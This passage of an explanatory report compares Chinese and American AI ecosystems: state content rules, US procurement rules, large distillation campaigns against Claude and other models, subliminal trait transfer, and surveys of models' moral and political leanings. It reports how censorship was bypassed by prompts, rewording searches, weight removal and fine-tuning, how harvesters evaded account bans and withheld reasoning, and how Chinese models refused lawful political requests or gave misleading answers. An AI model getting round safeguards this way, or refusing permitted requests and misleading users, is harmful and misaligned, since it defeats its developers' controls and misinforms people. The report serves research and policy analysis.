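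In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government between versions. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests when they were set in China, 24% when set in a foreign democracy and 29% when set in an invented place. Since the requests were otherwise the same, neither general caution nor a general tendency to refuse political requests can explain the difference.

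The models also refused requests for help with organising people more often than requests for help with expressing an opinion, by 27 percentage points. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors concentrate on posts that could lead to collective action and often leave criticism alone. The models were less selective, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

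American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy. Chinese law does not directly explain this difference. The American models may have learned from text about China that political activity there is dangerous, or their developers may have wanted to protect users. Some of the Chinese models' sensitivity could have similar causes, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation produced it.

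### The argument over the Chinese rules

The Chinese authorities present the rules as protection for the public. The introduction to the standard says that generative AI has made work and daily life more convenient, but has also created many new security risks and urgently needs a safety baseline. The strictest duties fall on services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The authorities regard national unity and social stability as public goods that such services could damage, much as they could damage someone's privacy or reputation. The standard also requires developers to let users keep their conversations out of training data, lets parents limit children's use, and prohibits discrimination by sex, age, health and region. According to Pan and Xu, the 2023 Measures also aim to encourage innovation, as AI rules in other countries do.

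Critics object mainly to the political items, which they say protect the government from the public. The experiments partly back this view. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise peaceful activity in *support* of a government. The rules can also lead models to mislead people. One model told Pan and Xu that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist. Waight and colleagues worry that a chatbot can make state messages look like neutral information and hide their source from the reader. In ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), the journalist Wenhao Ma adds the older complaint that censorship makes serious discussion of national politics impossible online. Ma also reports that, contrary to one of the critics' predictions, censorship has not stopped Chinese models from competing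 abroad.

### American rules for the models the government buys

The American federal government also sets conditions on models' values, but only for models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo by the White House budget director, explains how agencies must apply the order.

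The order has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

Since 11 December 2025, every new federal request or order for a language model has had to include terms on both principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) explained the requirements in an acquisition letter in May. At a minimum, sellers must provide a usage policy, documentation about the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for the results of bias tests, the model's standing instructions, and details of any training done abroad or any changes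 made to comply with another government's rules. It can cancel the contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation.

The memo sets no pass mark, provides no test questions, and doesn't describe a neutral answer about abortion or immigration, which leaves much to the judgment of the officials who apply it. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible.

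These rules will probably cause less divergence than the Chinese ones. A company could satisfy a federal customer by writing special instructions for that customer's version, without changing the public model. But maintaining two versions costs money, so some companies may prefer to adjust one model for everyone. The duty to disclose changes made for foreign governments could also discourage a company from selling the same model to the US government and in a country with strict content rules.

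The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. If it lapses, researchers could check whether any change it caused fades over the next few model releases, as a difference imposed by a rule should once the rule ends.

National patterns also appear outside China and the United States. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models with questions about political figures in six languages. It found refusals or selective omissions across the models, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. State rules could produce this pattern, but so could companies that want to avoid offending customers at home.

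### Where the restrictions sit

A developer can restrict a model by filtering its pretraining text, by changing its behaviour in post-training (fine-tuning and preference tuning), or by filtering the finished product's inputs and outputs. *Position* treats pretraining filters as the most laborious and most fundamental method. If the pretraining text omits an event, the model can't describe it unless later training or the user supplies the facts. Product filters don't change the model, and they affect the next generation only if the developer trains it on filtered conversations.

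The Chinese standard calls for measures at every stage, and DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is the best-known example of how they combine. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite the official app's replies about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the status of Taiwan. Because DeepSeek published the weights, anyone can run R1 without those filters. *R1dacted* (2025) collected more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censors and found that the censorship carries over, imperfectly, to models distilled from R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets such findings as a sign that DeepSeek introduced part of the restriction during training.

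Some evidence suggests that the refusals do not come from missing knowledge. Liu and colleagues asked Chinese models to classify political requests instead of helping with them. The three models that never refused this task correctly labelled 95% of simple criticism as involving no organising. They could recognise the distinction Chinese censors usually make between criticism and organising, even though their refusals did not follow it closely.

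Much of the restriction comes from post-training, so further training can reverse a good deal of it. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 fine-tuned to answer questions the original avoided. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes another method of finding the weights most closely tied to censorship and removing them. The edited models reportedly answer sensitive questions without refusing and keep most of their general ability. Removing weights adds no new facts to a model, so R1 must already have contained many of the answers.

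Users can sometimes get past a restriction without changing the model's weights. *R1dacted* reports that a simple prompt bypassed most of R1's censorship. In preliminary tests by Liu and colleagues, an automated search for alternative wordings obtained answers to 74.5% of the English-language political requests that Chinese models had initially refused. The restrictions therefore have the most effect on people who ask once and accept the answer.

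Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily remove its bias. A model that has learned to describe one-party rule as democracy may answer every question and still give the official view, and there is no particular reason to expect a method that targets refusals to change that. The removal may also be less complete than it looks. In the owl experiments by Vo and colleagues, a preference that no longer appeared in a model's answers under one prompt was still detectable in its internal activations. A developer who tests an edited model only on the questions used to edit it could miss something similar.

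A developer that uses a restricted model to train its successors can pass the restrictions on to them. DeepSeek builds its flagship by distillation, and the results from R1 suggest that some restrictions would survive the process. Chinese models might then keep avoiding certain subjects for a generation or two after the government stopped requiring it. A foreign company's model trained on R1's answers could also acquire some of the restrictions, even though Chinese law had never applied to the company.

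## What passes between ecosystems that are meant to be separate

Developers everywhere collect text from the same web, so a lot could pass between ecosystems without anyone planning it. Some developers also deliberately collect answers from foreign rivals' models, and others build on models whose weights a foreign company has published. These are reasons to doubt premise 4 of the argument for divergence, that little passes between ecosystems.

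### The shared web

The Chinese safety standard lets developers combine foreign and domestic data, and Chinese state media evidently appear in American training sets. Since companies rarely publish their training data, outsiders can't tell how much the two countries' training data overlaps.

Model-written text on the web includes ready-made datasets such as WildChat, the collection of GPT-3.5 conversations that Bhatia and colleagues used. By fine-tuning on WildChat, a Chinese developer can train a model on an OpenAI model's outputs without opening an OpenAI account.

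In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated a web that language models both read and write. They used three small models, one each from Meta (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France), and began with a pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool, wrote 40 one-sentence answers about the future of Bitcoin, and posted one of them. After 60 rounds, the models had written 180 of the 200 posts in the pool.

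The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distances between the three models' averages. The combined distance fell from over 20 to about 5. By the end, sample answers from DeepSeek and Mistral were almost word for word the same, and each model's own answers had lost most of their variety.

The models read the posts but never trained on them, so the agreement might well vanish if they lost access to the pool. Bitcoin is also an easier subject to agree on than abortion or Taiwan. Still, the experiment gives some idea of how a common pool could affect models from different countries if they came to rely on it heavily.

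### Harvesting a rival's answers

The largest documented transfer between these ecosystems occurs when Chinese developers distil American models. In February 2026, Anthropic published its first detailed figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot (the developer of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude. According to Just Security, an American forum on law and security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on Gemini.

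A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives much larger numbers. An exchange is one request and Claude's answer to it.

| Accused developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Up to February 2026 | Over 16 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
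| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Even if Alibaba kept only one exchange in a hundred, it would have 1.5 million examples, more than the roughly one million pairs in COIG-P. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the transcripts to train three versions of Qwen. It mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, and added an instruction to each request that made Claude write it out. Alibaba also allegedly used Claude to help develop the environments in which Qwen models practise tasks, so Claude could influence Qwen even without copied answers.

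Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, then returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. It kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted reasoning from them for training. The questions in this data come from one ecosystem and the answers from the other. If customers rated the answers, Moonshot would have been collecting Chinese feedback on an American model.

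OpenAI, too, accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The American government had taken the companies' side earlier that month, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory. In it, they accuse six Chinese developers of distillation and call it the core of the developers' strategy.

Some details in the advisory call for caution. It says DeepSeek harvested answers for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a source, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The agencies also infer how important distillation was from the size of the campaigns, and size alone doesn't show how much the answers changed the models.

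A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson calls the accusations groundless in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson describes distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and accuses Washington of double standards. This argument is mostly about whether distillation should be called an attack, and it doesn't establish how much distillation the named companies did.

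The evidence is strongest on the volume of traffic, because Anthropic can count the requests it receives. Senders are harder to identify when they use proxies, although Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions. The effect on the finished models is least certain, since a developer may discard most of what it collects and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with the companies they accuse. It seems very likely that harvesting happened on a large scale, but nobody has shown publicly what share of any Chinese model's training data came from it.

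### Published weights

Sharing a model's weights transfers more than sharing its answers, because anyone who downloads the weights gets the whole model. Some models draw on both the Chinese and American ecosystems. Perplexity's R1 1776 combined a Chinese model with American fine-tuning. DeepSeek did the reverse in January 2025, when it released versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on R1's answers.

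Researchers in the United States also use Chinese models routinely. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to write the documents that gave some of its models a preference for an animal. It is much harder to tell how many commercial products are built on foreign models, because a company can fine-tune a downloaded model and rename it.

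Fine-tuning might not remove a foreign base model's leanings. In experiments by Christian and colleagues, two reward models trained on identical feedback kept some of the differences between their base models. A country that builds its own assistants on a foreign base model could therefore import some of that model's values, even if local raters supply all the feedback.

### Attempts to close the borders

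American companies are trying to stop the harvesting. Anthropic doesn't allow access to Claude from China and bans accounts that get around the restriction. But Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Anthropic also withholds Claude's raw reasoning and returns a coded reference to it instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly got around this by giving the reference back to Claude in a new session and having it produce the full text. Withholding a model from the general public seems to work better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the public.

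The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected harvesters. If companies follow this advice, the text harvesters collect will be less representative of how the companies' models normally behave. China has threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese AI companies, so either side could add further barriers.

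Both countries also restrict exports of personal data, China through its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 and the United States through a Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data that took effect in April 2025. These rules matter most for user feedback, because conversations with chatbots often contain personal details. They do little to separate collections of public web pages. If Moonshot and DeepSeek did relay their customers' requests to Claude, the rules also don't reliably keep conversations within the country.

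None of these measures affects weights that a developer has already published. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run without an account. A government could forbid future releases, and existing copies would matter less as they became outdated.

In late 2026 the ecosystems are therefore much less separate than one would expect from the rules. Most of the documented traffic is answers from American models that reach Chinese developers. American developers have less reason to collect answers from weaker models, so Chinese influence on American models probably comes mainly through the web and published weights. User feedback tends to stay within its own ecosystem more than model answers do. The barriers are rising, but as of September Chinese developers were still finding ways past them.

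### How exchange limits a gap

Even a small exchange can matter if it recurs in every generation. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, published a theory of this in October. They treat models as nodes in a network. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of model i's synthetic data that comes from model j, and each model's weights add up to one. A model can also use its own output. In every round, model i chooses the parameters θ that maximise:

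average of log p_θ(x) over model i's own real data + λᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (average of log p_θ(x) over model j's previous output)

Here p_θ(x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to an example x, and λᵢ is the ratio of synthetic to real data. At λ = 1, half the training data is synthetic, and at λ = 9, 90% is.

Retraining can magnify small errors in the synthetic data. Wei and colleagues describe this with a factor βᵢ for each model, which is larger if the model uses more synthetic data and reacts more sharply to changes in it. They multiply every weight wᵢⱼ by βᵢ and collect the results in a matrix D. If the network has an equilibrium, it is guaranteed to return there after a small disturbance when

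ρ(D) < 1

The spectral radius ρ(D) is the factor by which a disturbance would grow or shrink each round in the long run if the errors always reinforced one another. The theorem also requires the synthetic data to stay reasonably close to each model's real data.

Exchange can help meet this condition. Suppose β is 1.1 for one model and 0.5 for another. The first model does not meet the condition on its own, but if each takes half of its synthetic data from the other, ρ(D) is 0.8 and the pair does.

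Now consider two lineages whose own human data have averages of 0 and 1 on some value. Assume that each model copies its training mixture exactly, and that both lineages use the same λ and take the same share w of their synthetic data from each other. At equilibrium, each model's average equals the average of its training mixture:

(1 + λ) · model's average = own data's average + λ · [(1 − w) · model's average + w · other model's average]

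Subtracting one lineage's equation from the other's gives:

gap = 1 / (1 + 2λw)

| Share of synthetic data from the other lineage | Gap if half the data is synthetic | Gap if 90% of the data is synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With no exchange, the lineages stay at 0 and 1, the positions of their own populations. When 90% of the training data is synthetic and 5% of that synthetic data comes from the other lineage, they settle at 0.24 and 0.76. The imports make up only 4.5% of each lineage's training data, yet they remove almost half the gap. The effect is this large because each generation also trains on its predecessor's output, which already reflects earlier imports.

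The documented distillation goes mostly one way. If only the second lineage imports, the first stays at 0 and the second moves from 1 to 1/(1 + λw), so the gap between them is 0.69 in the same example. A one-way flow therefore moves the importer's values towards the exporter's, and if the exporter's values later change, the importer's will partly follow.

The paper's model has no judges who push the lineages apart. Suppose we add them and, with 90% synthetic data, their local feedback widens the gap by 0.1 in every generation. Two isolated lineages would settle 2.0 apart, twice the difference between their populations. They would settle 1.05 apart with a 5% exchange in both directions, and 1.38 apart with a one-way flow of 5%.

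The push could also grow with the gap, for example if developers use their own models as judges. Without exchange, the gap then grows without limit if each generation's feedback adds more than 10% of the existing gap. A 5% exchange in both directions raises this threshold to 19%. Exchange can therefore stop a moderately self-reinforcing difference from growing forever, but not a strongly self-reinforcing one.

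Wei and colleagues tested the theory only on simple artificial data and on image generators. In the main test they repeatedly fine-tuned four generators, one with all ten categories of photographs and the others with only two or three each, such as cats and deer. More synthetic data and denser exchange generally made the generators' output more alike, except when the generators were isolated. The team attributes the differences between the isolated generators mainly to instability in training. If text models behave similarly, two lineages that exchange nothing could drift apart simply because their models are degrading.

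### When each lineage has its own judge

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study exchange between two models whose curators have different preferences. They trained two image generators and simulated one curator who prefers warm colours and another who prefers cool ones. At first, each generator's training data was half real photographs and half synthetic images that a curator selected. They then added 2,000 selected images per round to the first generator's data, which raised the share of selected images to 60%.

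When the first generator took at most 30% of its synthetic images from its rival, adding more synthetic images made its output warmer, as one would expect. When it took a larger share from the rival, adding more made its output less warm, because many of the added images reflected the rival's opposite taste. When both generators depended heavily on each other, neither satisfied its own curator, and extra selection made little difference.

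This means that more feedback doesn't always move a lineage towards the values of the people who give it. A Chinese developer might collect more preference data to make its model reflect local values, but end up with a model that reflects them less because a foreign model wrote most of the answers in that data. The annotators from five countries were in a somewhat similar position, since they could choose only among Llama's answers.

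The effect also depends on the kind of task. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small Qwen model, one to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. They then trained each copy on data from the other's task. Each improved on the new kind of text, but its score on its original task hardly changed. Similarly, training on another model's coding transcripts might have little effect on how a model answers moral questions.

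### Traits that the text does not mention

Subliminal learning, the effect behind the owl experiments, is a possible exception. The teacher and student in those experiments started from the same Qwen model, and the usual explanation for the effect depends on this. When two models share starting weights, training the student to produce output more like the teacher's also tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, which changes its behaviour on other subjects. This need not happen between unrelated models. Earlier attempts to pass traits between independently initialised models mostly failed, so shared starting weights seemed necessary.

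Tang and colleagues tested this in October 2026, mostly on Pythia, a family of small models that researchers have trained in several controlled versions. They followed the design of the owl experiments, using several animals, and measured the probability that the student named the teacher's animal when asked for its favourite. Control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

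The team ran the experiment thousands of times with different settings and counted the students that were more likely than every control to name the animal. The last column gives the typical gain among those students only.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
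| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different family | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would very rarely produce this many successes, so transfer between unrelated models is real, but it is usually weak. There were exceptions, including a run with different starting weights and data order that gained 61 points. However, the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability, which a developer would want to avoid.

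Part of the signal was simply how often each number appeared. When random numbers with about the same frequencies replaced the teacher's sequences, they still produced 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Frequency therefore explains less of the transfer in OLMo.

The owl experiments trained only a small set of added weights, which left doubt about whether transfer would also occur when all the weights were trained. Tang and colleagues observed that it did in Pythia. But they tested preferences for animals, trees and colours in small models without chat training, so their figures may not apply to moral values in commercial models.

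Transfer was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token of the student's own text, as DeepSeek's flagship does. Students picked up the preference about as reliably from an unrelated teacher as from one built on the same model, and it passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The filtered text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities still favoured the word "bear". When the researchers removed animal names from the training signal in one pair, almost none of the preference passed.

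The method needs detailed probabilities and compatible tokens, which matters for contact between countries. A developer can get both by downloading a suitable open-weight model, while someone who buys answers from Claude normally gets only the text. Published weights could therefore pass hidden preferences between ecosystems more reliably than harvested answers. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, so ordinary text may carry more than the results with number sequences suggest.

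Distillation can pass on much more through the explicit content of the text than through hidden signals in it. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, training on WildChat's conversations made a Llama model much more neutral on immigration. A Chinese developer who trains on a broad sample of Claude's conversations should expect similar changes in how its model advises users, discusses moral problems and responds to people in distress. If the developer keeps only coding and reasoning transcripts, fewer of Claude's values will be visible in the data, and the weak hidden transfer is unlikely to make up for that.

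Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards against misuse do not transfer when an unauthorised developer distils it. This is plausible for safeguards outside the model, such as filters and account bans, because Claude's answers don't contain them. A student model can, however, learn refusals from examples, as the models that inherited some of R1's censorship did, but a developer who wants useful answers has good reason to discard refusals. Distillation may therefore make Chinese and American models more alike in how they reason and talk to users while leaving them far apart in what they refuse.

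## How Chinese and Western models compare today

Chinese and Western models differ much less on general moral questions than on Chinese politics. On subjects such as divorce and corporal punishment, models from both China and the United States answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. On questions about the Chinese government, most Chinese models lean towards official positions, though how much they differ from Western models depends on the language, setting and scoring.

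### General morality

Haslett and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison of general moral values. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey items, in English and in Chinese. The system prompt described the model as Chinese, described it as American, or did not mention nationality. The team compared the questionnaire answers with those of about 500 people from each country, and the World Values Survey answers with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

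All 20 models answered more like American respondents than Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey items, a model's cosine similarity to an American was on average 0.30 higher than to a Chinese respondent. This gap was about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones, a difference of only 0.03. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and the model's country of origin made no detectable difference.

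Prompting models in Chinese or giving them a Chinese persona made their answers only slightly more similar to those of Chinese people. In the World Values Survey results, asking in a country's language raised a model's similarity to people from that country by 0.042, and a matching persona raised it by 0.038. Having a developer from that country raised it by 0.008, about a fifth of the effect of language. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that a Chinese model answering in Chinese, as a Chinese citizen, would still be about 0.2 more similar to Americans than to Chinese people.

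A few questions contributed most to the gap. The models and the American respondents found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits less justifiable. The Chinese models were slightly more permissive about homosexuality than the American models.

On the moral foundations questionnaire, the models resembled the Americans because of their answers about care. Both groups rated statements about care higher than any others, while the Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Loyalty and authority, which people often associate with Chinese culture, did not produce the resemblance, which grew when the researchers left out either one.

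A weakness of the questionnaire is that the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents, possibly because the Americans answered more alike, which would make almost any set of answers resemble theirs more. This weakness can't explain the whole result, because all 20 models tilted much more strongly toward the Americans than the Chinese average did. The World Values Survey items are better evidence because they separated the two populations properly.

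The statistics also make the effect of origin look more certain than it is. The team treated each pairing of a person with a model as a separate observation, which gives a huge sample and tiny margins of error. But the main World Values Survey comparison included only 15 models, because the other five refused some items, and the ten American models came from four companies. Choosing ten other Chinese models could easily shift a figure as small as 0.03, but would be much less likely to reverse a lean towards Americans that every model showed.

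Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about why Chinese and Western models are close on general morality. One possible reason is that about half the text on the web is in English. Distillation of American models may also have played a part, and Chinese developers' training methods draw on American work. Those methods commonly aim to make models harmless, which could raise their ratings for care wherever the developer is based. If any of these explanations is right, Chinese and Western developers share enough data or methods to keep their models similar, whatever their users think.

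### Studies that find two moral cultures

Some researchers have found the split that Haslett and colleagues did not find. In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with ERNIE Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They wrote 200 questions, half about individualism and half about *power distance*, the degree to which people accept unequal power. One question is whether an employee should put a groundbreaking personal project ahead of helping the team meet a deadline. In another, the model has to complete a sentence about why people respect the leader of a successful company.

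GPT-4 scored 1.21 on individualism and ERNIE Bot scored −0.89. On power distance, GPT-4 scored −1.05 and ERNIE Bot scored 0.76. Each model also closely matched the published cultural profile of its country. The researchers conclude that models inherit a "cultural gene" from their training text.

A hundred questions on each dimension may be enough to show that these two models differ, but not that Chinese and American models differ in general, because the study has only one model from each country. Two American models might differ just as much. The researchers also asked each question only once, at a setting that lets answers vary. Their description of the method names ERNIE Bot only as an example of the Chinese model they might have used, and gives one from Alibaba as another.

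In 2024, Xuelin Liu and colleagues tested two American and two Chinese models and likewise found the American ones individualist and the Chinese ones collectivist. Their only human comparison group was 30 Chinese university students. Haslett and colleagues point out that Liu's team used these students as a stand-in for Westerners, assuming that young, educated people are more individualist.

The age of the models might explain part of the conflict. The 2024 study tested GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM-2, and Chinese models of that period may have learned less from American ones. But two Chinese models from 2023 that Haslett and colleagues tested, Baichuan2 and Yi-34B, also answered more like Americans.

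Some studies compare the models only with each other, while others compare them with people, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that on some scale Chinese people average 2 and Americans 8, while a Chinese model scores 6 and an American model 9. A study of the first kind would report a cultural difference, because the models are three points apart. A study of the second kind would report that both lean American, because both are closer to the American average.

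This can't fully reconcile the results, since ERNIE Bot also matched the Chinese profile. A question about respected leaders may measure what a model's training data says about business in China more than the model's values. On balance, the evidence from 20 models and thousands of people is much stronger than the evidence from two or four models. However, developers have since replaced all 20 models, so the result may not hold for models in use in late 2026.

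### Chinese politics

The political comparisons are more recent and show a much clearer divide. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the evaluation company Vals AI, tested models with hundreds of open-ended questions about facts, opinions and matters of principle. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government positively by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sided with government authority on a question of principle. Scores ran from −1 to +1, with mixed answers at zero.

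The main chart ranks 25 models by how pro-China they are, and the top six are all Chinese: DeepSeek R1, Qwen3.8 Max, Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. The lowest is the American Grok 4.7, just below GPT-6 Astra. Among the 110 possible pairings of the ten Chinese models with the 11 American ones, the Chinese model ranks as more pro-China in 106. Country of origin predicts the order very well, although a ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are.

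The Chinese models vary a lot. MiMo V2.6 Pro ranks below three American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Solar Pro 4, a Korean model, ranks above four of the Chinese ones. Chinese models sometimes criticise the Chinese government. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and cited the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers.

DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, but most other recent Chinese models rarely do. These other models frequently endorse the official position in their answers, so a study that counts only refusals would now miss much of the difference between Chinese and Western models.

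Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a similar test in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech article about the test, the company put 967 hand-picked questions to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The questions covered subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. An automatic grader sorted the answers into balanced ones, statements of the party line, evasions and refusals.

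The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also measured political lean when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Its measure is the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model goes along with when answering a question. CAISI's later reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no political test.

Two smaller tests are useful because they compare answers across languages. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* scores answers about Taiwan out of ten and fails a model for refusing completely or repeating the Chinese Communist Party's account. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) collected more than 4,400 answers in French, English and Chinese from models that European companies offer. These include GLM, a Chinese model that the French company Mistral provides alongside its own.

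| Test | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha, reported by Jarvis AI | Share of balanced answers | Six Chinese models 17–41%; Claude Sonnet 5 70%; Mistral Small 92% |
| CAISI | Share of party talking points accepted | Kimi K2 Thinking about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
| *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* | Score out of 10 on Taiwan | DeepSeek Chat and Kimi K2.5 1; GPT-5.2 7; GPT-4o Mini 10 (same in both languages) |
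| Mendès France | Share of propaganda or refusals | GLM 64% in Chinese, 47% in English |

The figures aren't comparable. A model that accepts one of four talking points in every answer would score 25% on CAISI's measure, but Aleph Alpha's grader might rate none of those answers as balanced. The gap between Chinese and American models runs in the same direction in all the tests. The tests also show that American models are not perfectly neutral by the testers' own standards, since Claude Sonnet 5 failed to give a balanced answer 30% of the time.

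A restriction on Chinese politics can also affect answers about other countries, and this seems to depend more on how sensitive the subject is than on which country the question is about. CEIAS, a Central European research institute, found that Chinese models sometimes repeated Beijing's positions when asked about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities abroad. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi did this in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. In Aleph Alpha's test, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced answer about censorship in the United States but ended by defending the Chinese approach to the internet. However, Aleph Alpha found that the Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions that didn't directly concern China.

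### Language and setting

Most of the Chinese and American models in Ozerov's test gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. This agrees with Waight and colleagues' research on state media. The differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models. Answers also seemed slightly more pro-China in Simplified Chinese, which is used on the mainland, than in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

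The effect can be extreme in a model from neither country. Mendès France found that Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but never in French or English. Mistral Small, a different model, had the best score in Aleph Alpha's test. A European company that checked only its model's English answers would be badly misled about how the model answers Chinese-speaking users.

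Researchers disagree about how much language matters in Chinese models. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking much less restricted in English than in Chinese, but Kimi K2.5 failed the Taiwan test equally badly in both languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin.

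Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each team tested. CAISI normally downloads open-weight models and runs them on its own servers. A public chatbot can add filters and standing instructions, as DeepSeek's official app does, and these may apply the same restrictions in every language. Taiwan is also an especially sensitive subject, so a model might stick to the official position on it even in languages where it is otherwise fairly open.

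Ozerov tested whether language works as a clue to the user's location by keeping the question the same and adding a system prompt that named the country where a company was using the model. Chinese models generally became less pro-China when the prompt placed them in the United States, and some models gave answers more favourable to China when it placed them in mainland China. These models had apparently learned more than one way of answering, and the prompt affected which one they used.

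Ozerov ran Chinese models inside two agent harnesses, programs that let a model carry out coding tasks with tools. When asked the same kind of political questions there, the models typically refused less often and endorsed official positions less often. Forcing the models to answer yes or no also changed the results, sometimes substantially. For example, the small difference between Simplified and Traditional Chinese was much larger with multiple-choice questions.

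These results make it harder to say what a model's political values are. If a value is a stable tendency across many prompts, a lean that disappears when the user's stated location changes is a weak value. But a model that reliably sides with the Chinese government for users in Beijing and criticises it for users in Boston does have a stable pattern, even though its average score would look moderate. A comparison of two lineages should report results separately for each language and stated location, because the average gap would change if the mix of languages changed between tests, even if both models stayed the same.

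### Models with mixed ancestry

A company's nationality is only a rough guide to where its models come from. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports over three billion downloads of Qwen and names Airbnb and Uber among its American users. Some developers have fine-tuned Qwen to reduce its pro-China lean. Ozerov found lower scores in some of these versions, although the lean could still appear.

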